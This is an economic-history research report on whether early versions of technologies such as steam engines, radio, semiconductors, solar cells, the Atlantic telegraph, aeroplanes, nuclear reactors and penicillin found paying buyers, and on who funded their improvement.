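A steady fall in cost can still lead to a sudden rise in sales. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. Solar panels had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year, so they would probably match the rival's price after about 11 years. If customers cared only about price, most of them might then switch to solar quickly.

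But these 53 technologies are a poor sample for testing whether early versions sell. Farmer and Lafond chose them mainly because data was available, and a product usually has a unit cost only once somebody is making it. Any years a technology spent in laboratories without a customer would therefore be missing from the data. They do cite Funk and Magee's work on technologies that improved quickly before production grew much, so somebody must have paid for that progress without much help from sales.

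Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use patents to cover far more technologies. They sorted about 97 per cent of American patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 groups. Among 30 technologies whose rates of improvement had already been measured, those with patents more central to the network of citations linking later patents to earlier ones tended to improve faster. They used this relationship to estimate a rate of improvement for every group.

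Most technologies improved slowly. The average was about 19 per cent a year, and 82.7 per cent of the groups improved by less than 25 per cent. The slowest was mechanical hair removal and skin treatment, at 1.9 per cent, and the fastest was software for managing computer networks, at about 229 per cent. The method gives each technology a single average rate, so it can't show jumps.

A technology's rate of improvement also doesn't show how much money it earns. By this estimate, pharmaceuticals improve by only about 7 per cent a year and oil and gas drilling by 6.5 per cent, yet companies in both industries earn a great deal. People who need a medicine will pay for it whether or not a much better one is coming next year.

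### What a dataset on income would need

None of these datasets records revenue, partly because the researchers were asking other questions and partly because revenue is harder to find. Researchers can measure a pyramid or look up a speed record in a newspaper, but sales figures are often private, firms combine several products in one set of accounts, and the accounts of failed firms may not survive. AI Impacts preferred measures it could find data for, and Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had the data and could compare it across technologies.

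Prices alone aren't enough to calculate revenue either. When a product's price halves, revenue halves if customers buy the same number but doubles if they buy four times as many. A researcher would need prices and quantities for every year, with zeros for years without sales, since leaving those years out would hide the technologies that earned nothing early on.

The dataset would also need:

- a sample that ignores later success, such as technologies drawn at random from Singh and colleagues' patent groups or, for older inventions, from the catalogues of industrial exhibitions
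- a rule for identifying the full version, written before anyone looks at the sales figures
- the sellers' costs, for the profit test
- the cost of developing each new version and who paid it, for the funding test
- separate figures for government and private buyers, and for components sold for other uses

AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps would also need to change, because if a technology has earned nothing for twenty years, its first £100 sale is infinitely far ahead of the earlier trend. More useful measures would be the share of peak yearly revenue that arrived within, say, three years, and the revenue earned before the full version existed.

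The sample would have to be fairly large. If half of all technologies had profitable precursors, a random sample of 38 would give an estimate accurate to within about 16 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. With 200 technologies, the margin would be about 7 points. Deciding which early products belong to which technology would be much of the work, and two researchers should do it separately to see how often they agree.

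## Technologies whose early versions found paying buyers

Without a dataset on early income, the best evidence comes from the histories of individual technologies. Steam engines, electricity, radio, semiconductors and solar cells all sold in crude forms before they became transformative. Who paid to improve them varied a good deal.

### Steam

The full version is again the factory engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but it could suck water up only about 20 feet and used a lot of fuel. Newcomen's first engine, at a coal mine in Dudley in 1712, raised 5,000 gallons an hour from 153 feet down, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution*. Kanefsky's *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* lists more than 2,500 engines built in Britain during the century. Those built before 1776 were all Newcomen engines, apart from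 a few Savery pumps.

The Dudley engine delivered about four horsepower. *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen 2010) reports that an early Newcomen engine burned 44 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. At that rate, the Dudley engine would have burned nearly two tons a day if it pumped day and night. If a customer far from the coalfields had paid £1 a ton, the fuel would have cost almost £700 a year. But a coal mine could burn refuse it couldn't sell, so its fuel cost almost nothing.

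The economic historian Robert Allen bases his explanation of the Industrial Revolution on Britain's high wages and cheap coal. A machine that burned a lot of coal to save labour could be profitable there and lose money elsewhere. Even in Britain, he says, the famous early machines barely covered their costs. Engineers spent more than a century improving the steam engine, and by 1847 an efficient pumping engine needed only 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At £1 a ton, coal for a four-horsepower pump would then have cost less than £50 a year, and steam could be profitable almost anywhere.

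The spread of the Newcomen engine abroad fits this explanation. Belgium had the largest coal industry on the continent and the most engines after Britain, according to Allen, quoted in *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*. People in other countries knew about the engine and could get parts and English mechanics, but they made little use of it.

Cornwall's copper and tin mines were a harder market for steam engines because their coal came by sea. *Power & Profit* (O'Sullivan, 2021) finds that engines became more common there after 1741, when the government agreed to refund the duty on the coal they burned. The Cornish mines had installed about 60 by 1775. Because their coal was expensive, the mines then became the best customers for James Watt's engine. It used less coal because it condensed its steam in a separate vessel and so didn't have to reheat the cylinder at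 every stroke. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives its coal use as about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour, compared with about 30 for earlier Newcomen engines.

Watt and his partner, the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal. At the Chasewater mine in 1777 they calculated a saving of £3,090 a year, which would have given them about £1,030. Their income from Cornwall peaked at £9,241 in 1786.

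Boulton and Watt made a profit while many of their customers lost money. O'Sullivan thinks the calculations overstated the advantage of Watt's engine by comparing it with older engines that would have been too expensive to run at all. At one mine, Poldice, the formula set a fee equal to 80 to 100 per cent of the new engine's coal bill. The engines also helped Cornwall produce more copper just as a rival in Anglesey was expanding, and by 1787 all but one of the major Cornish mines were making large losses.

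Newcomen's engine had shown that people would pay for steam power, but the income from it didn't finance Watt's engine. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* traces Watt's funding to Boulton's hardware business, Boulton's wife's fortune of £28,000, and loans from friends and bankers. At the end of 1781 the engine firm had to get money from the hardware firm to pay its workmen. Income from Cornwall then began to rescue the engine firm, and in 1783 Boulton used it to cut his bank debt by £10,000.

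By 1782 Watt had an engine that could turn machinery, but he doubted it would earn much. He calculated that year that one mill would bring in no more than £20 a year, which would "do little more than pay the trouble". Income from Cornish pumps helped the firm survive long enough to sell factory engines, though borrowed money had covered much of the earlier work.

#### A long wait for growth

Steam engines sold for about a century before they made much difference to the British economy. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, found that they contributed little to growth before 1830 and had their greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Nicholas Crafts's earlier working paper gives these figures for stationary power:

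| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |

The 1760 cost is for a mine pump, and the other costs are for a textile mill near cheap coal. Steam only caught up with water power in 1830, and cheaper, high-pressure engines made it worth using in many more places.

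Crafts estimates the effect on growth from what the country saved as steam power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved almost £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output, adding about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. He then adds the effect of giving each worker more steam power.

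By this method, steam added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Between 1850 and 1870 it added 0.38 points, mostly through the railways. Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) uses Crafts's work to put steam's contribution at two fifths of all growth in output per worker in those twenty years.

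Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, argues that the nineteenth-century figures miss many engines. They depend partly on official factory returns, and the 1870 return listed 3 silk factories in Suffolk, while a trade directory from the year before listed 14 silk mills there. Bottomley also rejects the assumption that water or wind could always have replaced steam at a higher price. He gives good reasons to think steam mattered more by 1870 than Crafts estimated. But the eighteenth-century figures come from a separate, better count of engines, so Crafts's finding that steam had little effect on growth in Newcomen's and Watt's time is more secure.

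### Electricity

In its full version, electricity from central power stations runs factories and lights homes. People paid for electricity for more than forty years before the first of these stations opened.

The telegraph needed so little current that batteries could power it. In 1839 the Great Western Railway began using one along the 13 miles between Paddington and West Drayton. The instruments were slow and expensive, but nothing else could send a message ahead of a train. By the 1870s Western Union, the largest American telegraph company, was one of the country's biggest and most profitable businesses.

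Electroplaters used electric current to cover cheap metal with a thin layer of silver. Elkington's, a Birmingham firm, patented a plating process in 1840 and a few years later began using one of the first industrial generators. Electricity was too expensive for powering a mill, but plating a fork took very little, and customers would pay well for something that looked like solid silver.

Arc lamps, which pass a current between two carbon rods, needed more power. They were too bright for a living room and somebody had to keep replacing the rods, but a single lamp could light a large area, so they found buyers for use in lighthouses, streets and big shops. In 1879 a company in San Francisco charged $10 a week per lamp for light from dusk until midnight, except on Sundays.

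Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 to supply smaller lamps that people could use indoors. The station didn't make a profit until 1884. Edison had earned money from telegraph inventions before he worked on lighting, and his backers included bankers and men from Western Union. Telegraph income therefore helped pay for electric light, but mostly through an inventor and investors who moved from one business to the other. Arc light sales contributed more directly, because they gave manufacturers a reason to build better generators.

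Factories were slower to benefit from electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery at the end of the 1890s and didn't supply half until about 1920.

David thinks much of the delay came from the factories. An owner might replace a steam engine with one large electric motor but keep the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let the owner arrange the machines in the order of the work and use a lighter, single-storey building. That usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. Crafts, citing David, says electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years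 after the first commercial power stations opened.

### Radio

If the full version of radio is broadcasting, one of its precursors is the laboratory equipment that the German physicist Heinrich Hertz built in the late 1880s to test whether electromagnetic waves existed. It only had to produce a detectable spark across a room for that test, and nobody bought it to send messages.

Guglielmo Marconi founded a company in London in 1897 to send telegraph messages by radio. His transmitters could send only dots and dashes, and they interfered with one another. On land they competed with telegraph wires, but a ship out of sight of the shore had no other way to send a message. The Royal Navy ordered 32 sets in 1900, and passenger lines soon began renting equipment with an operator.

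Radio at sea clearly found paying buyers, but Marconi's company paid its ordinary shareholders no dividend until around 1910. The company spent heavily on trying to send messages across the Atlantic, so shareholders were funding a better version of radio long before income from ships could cover the work.

Broadcasting also needed the vacuum tube, or valve, which can amplify a weak signal and produce the steady waves that carry speech and music. The American telephone company AT&T wanted valves to strengthen long-distance calls. It bought rights to Lee de Forest's valve for $50,000 in 1913 and opened a telephone line across the United States in 1915. Armies and navies ordered valves in large numbers during the First World War.

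In 1920 a Pittsburgh department store advertised radio sets from $10 for listening to concerts broadcast by an amateur. The amateur's employer, the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse, realised that regular programmes would sell receivers and started a station that November. American sales of radio equipment rose from about $60 million in 1922 to $358 million in 1924.

In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), Daniel Levinthal uses radio as his main example. He compares its history to how a new species can form when a few animals reach a new habitat. The equipment hardly changes when it moves into a new use, but the new users care about different features. Hertz, for example, needed to detect a wave, while shipping lines needed range. If the new users also have more money to spend, engineers can improve those features quickly, and the better equipment may then suit another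 use.

Levinthal's account explains how a technology can change abruptly in the market while its engineering develops gradually. It is less useful for prediction, because it gives no way to tell whether a richer use exists. Marconi could identify ships as a market before he had many customers, but few people in 1900 would have predicted that the large market would be music at home. The account also doesn't require the old use to pay for the new one. In radio it mostly didn't, since telephone companies and governments paid for much of the work on valves.

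### Semiconductors

Semiconductors are materials, such as germanium and silicon, whose ability to carry current engineers can control. This report counts cheap general-purpose computing, which began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, as the full version of semiconductor technology. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947. It could do many of the jobs of a vacuum tube with far less space and power.

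Early transistors were expensive and noisy, and they worked badly in heat or at high frequencies. These faults mattered less in a hearing aid, which handles speech at about body temperature. The Sonotone 1010 went on sale at the end of 1952 for $229.50, with one transistor and two miniature valves. Its buyers already paid a lot for hearing aids and often replaced batteries, so they would pay extra for a transistor, which used less power. Within about two years, nearly all new hearing aids used transistors.

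Raytheon made transistors for hearing aids and, in 1953, sold the ones that weren't good enough for that use to hobbyists for $7.60 each. A single production line could therefore serve two groups of buyers with different quality requirements.

The first commercial transistor radio, the Regency TR-1, went on sale in 1954 for $49.95. It didn't sound very good, but it fit in a pocket, and about 100,000 were sold in the first year. Regency made little money from it. The radio was more valuable to Texas Instruments, which supplied the transistors and needed a reason to make them in bulk.

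Military customers would pay much more for parts that were light and reliable. In 1958 IBM bought 100 transistors from a new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, at $150 each for a bomber's computer. The armed forces were also the first large market for integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) gives the American figures:

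| Year | Average price | Total sales | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% |

These figures imply that yearly sales rose from about 80,000 circuits to 134 million. The price fell by 95 per cent, but revenue grew 78-fold because so many new buyers could afford the product.

Semiconductors come closest to clearly passing the funding test. Fairchild became profitable soon after its first sales, and its engineers developed the manufacturing process that made integrated circuits practical. Two of its founders left in 1968 to start Intel with investors' money. Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, then paid Intel to design a set of chips, one of which became the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. However, the money for the original transistor came from AT&T's telephone customers,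 not from semiconductor sales.

### Solar cells

Bell Laboratories announced the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The full version, solar power that can compete with other electricity on the grid, was still very distant. Daryl Chapin, one of the inventors, calculated in 1956 that enough cells to run a house would cost $1.43 million.

Solar cells were worth buying for satellites even at hundreds of dollars a watt. A satellite needs much less power than a house, nobody can change its batteries when they run out, and the cells cost very little compared with the launch. The American satellite Vanguard 1 went into orbit in March 1958 with one transmitter running on batteries and another on solar cells that produced less than a watt. The battery transmitter stopped in June, and the solar one lasted until 1964.

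Space agencies wanted efficient, reliable solar cells and had little reason to demand cheap ones. Elliot Berman, a chemist whose company the oil firm Exxon backed, looked for customers who would accept lower-quality cells. He used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected and protected them with simpler materials. Oil companies bought his panels to power warning lights on platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where replacing a battery meant sending out a boat.

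Solar power cost much more than grid electricity, so governments made up the difference for homes connected to the grid. Japan began subsidising solar roofs in 1994. From 2000, German law gave owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity, and guaranteed the price for 20 years. Other electricity customers covered the cost through their bills.

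The approximate prices below are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the early ones look higher still.

| Date | Main use | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Demonstrations and trials | $300 |
| Early 1970s | Satellites | $100 |
| 1973 | Buoys, oil platforms and other remote equipment | $20 |
| 2000 | Subsidised roofs | $5 |
| 2025 | Grid power, at Chinese export prices | $0.10 |

Solar cells have had paying buyers since the 1950s, but manufacturers' profits have been uneven, even now that the full version exists. Longi, one of the largest Chinese manufacturers, lost about 8.6 billion yuan in 2024, when Chinese factories were making more panels than they could sell at a good price and most of the benefit went to buyers.

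The funding test is harder to apply to solar. Manufacturers used income from German and Japanese sales to build larger factories, which helped make panels cheaper, but many of those sales depended on subsidies. Solar passes if any income from selling panels counts, and probably fails if buyers have to spend their own money.

### What the early buyers had in common

| Technology | Early buyers | Sale test | Profit test | Funding test |
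|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Coal mines, then Cornish copper mines | Passed | Passed, often narrowly at first | Failed for Watt's first engine, partly passed for the factory engine |
| Electricity | Railways, electroplaters, streets and shops | Passed | Passed for the telegraph | Partly passed, often through investors |
| Radio | Navies and shipping lines | Passed | Failed for about a decade | Mostly failed |
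| Semiconductors | Hearing-aid makers, radio makers and the military | Passed | Passed for several suppliers | Mostly passed after the first transistor |
| Solar cells | Satellites, remote equipment and subsidised roofs | Passed | Mixed | Passed only with subsidies |

In all five cases, the first buyers could tolerate a fault that would have ruled the product out for most people. Coal mines could use a wasteful engine, and ships could use a radio that didn't carry speech. The alternatives were also unusually bad for these buyers. A satellite couldn't connect to the grid, and a valve hearing aid went through batteries quickly. Buyers of subsidised rooftop solar panels were the exception. They already had good electricity and bought panels largely because the law made it worthwhile.

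High prices didn't always matter, because many early buyers needed very little of the product. A hearing aid used one transistor, and the Vanguard 1 satellite used less than a watt of solar power. Buyers of Newcomen's steam engines, by contrast, ran large engines day and night, which they could afford because their fuel was cheap.

A technology can sell in its first market and still fail to reach the next one if the first is too small or too different. Semiconductors did well partly because buyers existed at many levels of price and quality, so a cheaper or better transistor nearly always had another use. For solar cells, the gap between the market for remote equipment and the market for ordinary roofs was much wider, and governments had to help them reach the second.

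These conditions help explain why people bought crude versions, but they explain much less about who paid for better ones. Ship radio and Newcomen's engine both earned money before their full versions existed, but most of the money for the next important step came from elsewhere. Early sales still helped in these cases by training engineers and showing investors that customers existed, benefits that the accounts alone would not show.

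Five successes can't show how often early versions sell, or that the right first buyers are enough for a technology to become widely used. Fuel cells, for example, powered American spacecraft from 1965, so like solar cells they had a rich early customer that cared little about price. They still produce only a tiny share of the world's electricity.

Comparing the same technology in different places is a little more informative. Mine owners in several countries could buy Newcomen's engine, but it spread mainly where they had coal to burn. This is decent evidence that cheap fuel caused the early sales, but it doesn't prove that the factory engine depended on those sales. A rich backer might have paid for one anyway, as Boulton's hardware business paid for Watt's first engines.

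## Technologies that earned little before a threshold, or lived on public money

Early steam engines and transistors sold to buyers who could tolerate a crude version. The Atlantic telegraph, the aeroplane, nuclear energy and penicillin had few or no such buyers, and in most of these cases governments or private backers paid for the important steps.

### The Atlantic telegraph

The full version here is a cable that carries paid messages between Europe and America every day. The first one began service in 1866. By then, telegraph companies had been making money from lines on land for years. In Britain the Electric and the Magnetic companies were profitable, though most of their smaller rivals were not.

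Short sea cables had also found customers. The railway engineer Thomas Crampton raised £15,000, half of it his own, for a cable from Dover to Calais in 1851. *The Story of the Atlantic Cable* (Bright, 1903) calls the cable a lasting success. Within ten years the company that ran the Channel cables had at least six good ones, between 25 and 117 miles long.

Crossing the Atlantic was a much bigger step. The landing points in Ireland and Newfoundland were 1,640 nautical miles apart, and the longest cable anyone had successfully laid was 110 miles. A cable that reached only partway across the ocean would have had no customers. The engineer F. N. Gisborne tried to build a partial crossing, with a land line across Newfoundland to pick up messages from ships arriving from Europe and carrier pigeons to cover the next stretch of sea. He ran out of money after about forty miles.

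Cyrus Field, a retired American merchant, took up Gisborne's scheme and extended it across the ocean. The company he helped to found in 1856 raised £350,000, mostly from shareholders in the Magnetic company, whose Irish lines would carry the extra traffic. Field had reserved £75,000 of shares for Americans, but they bought only £27,000 worth. The British and American governments together promised £28,000 a year, or 8 per cent of the capital, but only while the cable worked. So profits from land telegraphs helped pay for the ocean cable indirectly, as early railway dividends paid for later lines.

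Engineers finished the Atlantic cable in August 1858. According to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*, Queen Victoria's 99-word greeting took sixteen and a half hours to send. Burns, a historian of the cables, lists no messages after 1 September, and the last faint signal came on 20 October.

The failure had little to do with any physical limit. The chief engineer had asked for copper wire weighing 392 pounds per nautical mile, but the company chose wire weighing 107 pounds, partly because it was in a hurry and partly because the physicist Michael Faraday and the telegraph inventor Samuel Morse favoured thin wires. Its electrician then applied about 2,000 volts to the cable, which ruined the insulation. Bright, the chief engineer's son, had a reason to blame other people, but several independent experts also blamed the high voltage.

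The 1858 cable fails all three tests, because the company never ran a regular paid service. The cable was still very valuable to the British army, which on 31 August used two short messages to cancel orders for two regiments to leave Canada. This saved between £50,000 and £60,000, equal to about a seventh of the company's capital. The company earned nothing extra from the messages, because it carried government messages free in return for the subsidy.

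Public funding had a worse result in the Red Sea. The Spectator's *The Red Sea Telegraph Company* describes how the British government guaranteed shareholders in a cable to India a dividend for fifty years. No complete message ever travelled the cable's full length, and Bright reports that it cost Britain £36,000 a year until shortly before he wrote. After the failure, the government held a long inquiry into how to build cables, which probably helped the Atlantic project more than the subsidies did.

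Investors were now wary. Field addressed a meeting of rich merchants in Boston, who passed resolutions praising the project, but "not a man subscribed a dollar". The firm that made the cables took on most of the risk. For the 1865 attempt, it took so much of its payment in shares that it supplied more than half of the £600,000 capital. That cable broke about two thirds of the way across. For the next attempt, the firm put up another £100,000, and its contract paid £500,000 whether or not the cable worked, plus £100,000 if it did.

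The new cable opened on 28 July 1866 and made money at once. A message cost £20 for twenty words, and a customer quoted in Scientific American's *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* complained of paying £24 because the office also charged for the date. *Anglo-American Telegraph Company (Limited)*, a newspaper summary of the directors' report, gives net earnings of £81,880 for the first five months. At that rate, the cable would have earned enough to pay for another in about three years.

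It did this with little traffic. In three months of 1867 it carried only 2,772 commercial messages, about 5 per cent of its capacity. When the company then halved the price, revenue rose from $2,500 to $2,800 a day, so traffic must have more than doubled.

High profits attracted competitors. By August 1868, The Spectator was reporting that a French company wanted to raise £1.2 million for a rival cable. By 1903 there were fifteen Atlantic cables, and the price had fallen from £1 a word to a shilling. The cables' combined revenue was about £1.2 million a year on more than £20 million of capital, a return of at most 6 per cent before running costs. Users benefited much more than shareholders. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) used newspaper records of the cotton trade to estimate that the telegraph's efficiency gains were worth 8 per cent of the value of exports.

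### Aeroplanes

People bought gliders before anyone could fly a powered aircraft. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal sold at least nine copies of one of his gliders. He lived mainly off a factory that made boilers and steam engines, and glider sales covered little of the cost of developing better ones.

Governments also paid early, with poor results. In 1898 Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, got about $50,000 of public money to build an aeroplane that could carry a person. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* puts his total spending at $73,000, including Smithsonian funds. His machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903, and a second attempt failed on 8 December (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *The Aerodrome*). The Wright brothers flew nine days later. They had spent less than $1,000, which came from their bicycle business (Grinder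 and Cooper, 2017, *Winning Without Subsidies*).

Early income matters for funding when the next version is expensive. The first aeroplane cost little enough that the Wrights could pay for it from their bicycle business, so whether gliders sold made almost no difference to them.

The Wright brothers' longest flight of 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and nobody wanted to buy their aeroplane. By late 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour, but they feared that rivals would copy them, so they stopped flying for over two years and refused to demonstrate the aeroplane until a buyer had signed a contract. The United States Army turned them down at first, then signed in 1908. The next year it paid them $30,000, including a $5,000 bonus for speed.

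The public paid to watch aeroplanes before many people paid to travel in them. In 1910 the Wrights' company started a team of exhibition pilots and charged organisers $1,000 for each day a pilot flew. The pilot got $50 of that, plus $20 a week. The team was good business for a short time, but two of its best pilots died within weeks of each other that year, and the company closed it in 1911.

The First World War made aircraft into a large industry. American factories built 49 aircraft in 1914 and about 14,000 in 1918. Orders stopped when the war ended, and in 1922 the factories built only 263. The war had improved aircraft, but it also ruined the market for new ones, because anyone who wanted one could buy army surplus for a few hundred dollars.

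#### Airmail and the DC-3

American airlines of the 1920s depended largely on payments for carrying mail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* reports that in 1926 they got $3 a pound for flying mail a thousand miles. An airline would have had to charge a 150-pound passenger $450 to earn as much per pound. The payments were larger than the postage on the letters, so one airline in effect mailed huge numbers of Christmas cards to itself, because each card cost it 9 cents and brought in 18 cents.

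In 1934 Congress held the airlines to the low prices they had bid for temporary airmail contracts. All the carriers began to lose money, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. This is fairly strong evidence that passenger fares didn't yet cover the airlines' costs. The losses also gave airlines a good reason to want an aeroplane that could make a profit without mail.

The Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936 and carried 21 passengers, compared with 14 on the model before it. The commission's page *The Douglas DC-3* states that it was the first airliner to make a profit from passengers without any subsidy. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the DC-3 Revolutionized Air Travel* quotes a museum curator who says, more cautiously, that it is widely considered the first that was "capable of making money" that way.

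The claim appears to go back at least to C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines. EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, quotes him as calling the DC-3 the first aeroplane that could make money just by hauling passengers. Smith was not a neutral source, because his company had asked Douglas for the design. He also said only that the aeroplane could make money this way, not that any airline actually lived on fares.

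Airlines continued to take mail money. In one year of the late 1930s the Post Office paid them $14.6 million, according to Time's *Transport Profit and Problem*. Airmail revenue was $15.3 million, which covered the payments for the first time, so the mail was no longer an obvious subsidy. But the airlines still used government facilities and services for free, and *Air Mail Subsidy of Commercial Aviation* quotes the view, from a 1941 book, that paying for those as well would be much harder. The DC-3 could probably cover its own running costs from fares, but it goes too far to say that it operated "without any subsidy".

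As the dispute over the Flyer showed, the verdict depends on the choice of full version:

| Full version | Precursors | Did they sell? | Who paid for the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled powered flight, 1903 | Gliders | A few | The Wrights' bicycle business |
| The warplanes of 1918 | Army and exhibition aeroplanes | Yes, in small numbers | War budgets |
| The airliners of the late 1930s | Warplanes, mail planes and early airliners | Yes, with governments as the main buyers | Airlines and manufacturers, helped by mail payments |

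Someone who picks the DC-3 will find more than twenty-five years of sales before it, but most of the money came from taxpayers.

### Nuclear energy

Companies sold radioactive materials long before anyone could get useful power from them. In the early 1920s a gram of radium cost about $100,000. Hospitals used it to treat cancer and watchmakers used it in glowing paint. Manufacturers used uranium from the same ore to colour glass and pottery.

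Radium gives off energy by decaying on its own, not through the chain reaction used in a reactor or bomb. But reactors and bombs both contain uranium, which companies had already sold for another use, so uranium passes the sale test as a precursor. The income didn't pay for any reactors, but the radium business left a Belgian company with more than a thousand tons of rich uranium ore from its mine in the Congo, which was in a New York warehouse when the American government came looking for uranium in 1942.

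The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Each split, or fission, releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more atoms. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago got this chain reaction to sustain itself in a pile of graphite and uranium.

#### Why a nearly critical pile is useless

Let k be the neutron multiplication factor from Yudkowsky's reactor example. When k is below 1 every chain dies out, but uranium always gives off a few stray neutrons that start new ones. If S stray neutrons appear every second, the total number of neutrons per second is

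S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

Of these, S × k / (1 − k) come from fission. A fission produces about 2.5 neutrons and releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the power is easy to work out. With a million stray neutrons a second, it comes to:

| k | Steady power |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 watts |
| 0.99 | 0.001 watts |
| 0.999 | 0.01 watts |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 watts |
| Just above 1 | Keeps rising until something stops it |

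When a graphite reactor's neutron multiplication factor is 0.9999, its builders have paid for nearly all of it, but it produces too little power to light a torch bulb. Slightly more uranium and graphite takes the factor above 1, and the power then grows for as long as the operators allow, up to the limit set by how fast they can remove the heat.

Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. Doubling a pile's width in every direction gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Below a certain size, too many escape to sustain a chain reaction, however carefully the pile is built from the same materials.

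The jump in power was predictable. Fermi's group had built about thirty smaller piles and measured how the neutrons multiplied in each. As the Chicago pile grew, they used the readings to predict how many more layers it would need. A well-informed investor could also have followed the pile's progress toward the threshold, but would have had nothing to sell before the pile reached it.

The Chicago pile produced nothing a customer could use, even after it crossed the threshold. Its purpose was to show that a chain reaction was possible. It had no cooling system and ran at half a watt on its first day.

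#### The bomb, then submarines, then power stations

An atomic bomb needs a chain reaction that grows extremely fast, which requires a critical mass of nearly pure material. Half that amount would not explode. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget therefore went on huge plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium, which the government had to pay for before it had a weapon. Grace puts the project's cost at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

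A private company probably could not have done this. The scientists disagreed widely about how powerful the first explosion would be, and Korzekwa notes that some expected the device to fail completely. Selling shares would also have revealed the project to the enemy. A market had very little time to develop, since the first test came only six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Grace observes that by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, a huge effort to build one was already worthwhile.

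Commercial nuclear electricity, a different full version of the technology, arrived much more gradually. The United States Navy was the first buyer with a strong reason to want a reactor. A diesel submarine has to come up for air to run its engines, but a reactor needs no air, so the navy would pay far more for nuclear power than any electricity company. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

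The first large American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. Its design came from a cancelled aircraft carrier project. The federal government paid most of the cost, and the local electricity company bought the steam. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete power stations at fixed prices to encourage orders, and lost heavily on them. Early reactors therefore pass the sale test, mostly fail the profit test, and fail the funding test without public money.

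Submarines did for reactors roughly what satellites did for solar cells, except that the smallest useful reactor was already a major engineering project.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould in his London laboratory killed bacteria. The full version, penicillin that doctors could prescribe routinely, took until about 1945. In the meantime, Fleming's laboratory used the crude liquid from the mould to clear unwanted bacteria out of its cultures. The liquid was useful for that, but it never became much of a product.

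Penicillin was unstable and hard to purify, and scientists disagreed about whether it would work inside the body. Fleming thought it was suitable only for surface infections. Korzekwa attributes a delay of about ten years largely to this scepticism and misunderstanding. In the late 1930s, drug companies also had an easier product to sell in the new sulfa drugs, which chemists could make in bulk and which were far better than earlier treatments for infection.

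Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on penicillin at Oxford in 1939 with grants from British public funds and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. In February 1941 they gave the drug to a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, and the team recovered some of the penicillin from his urine and reused it, but the supply ran out and he died.

This was a kind of threshold, since half a course of treatment may save nobody, but it was very low. Once a laboratory could make enough for one patient, it could treat two by doubling its output, and there was no equivalent of the nearly critical pile. A small company could in principle have sold a few courses at a very high price and expanded from there.

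American companies also hesitated because they expected chemists to find a way to synthesize penicillin, which would make factories for growing the mould worthless. Chemists didn't manage a practical synthesis until the 1950s, and it never replaced growing the mould, which was still cheaper.

The Second World War brought penicillin into mass production. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found a richer liquid for growing the mould and a much more productive strain. Officials got competing firms to share what they learned. The companies paid for most of the new plants themselves, but they received generous tax treatment and had a guaranteed buyer in the armed forces. American production rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945. The price of a dose fell from $20 in 1943 to less than a dollar by 1946.

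Penicillin failed all three tests for about fourteen years. Companies then made money from it very quickly, but mostly by using methods that public laboratories had developed.

### Four different obstacles

| Technology | Main obstacle to early income | How someone got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph | The cable had to cross the whole ocean | Private investors and the cable makers took the risk |
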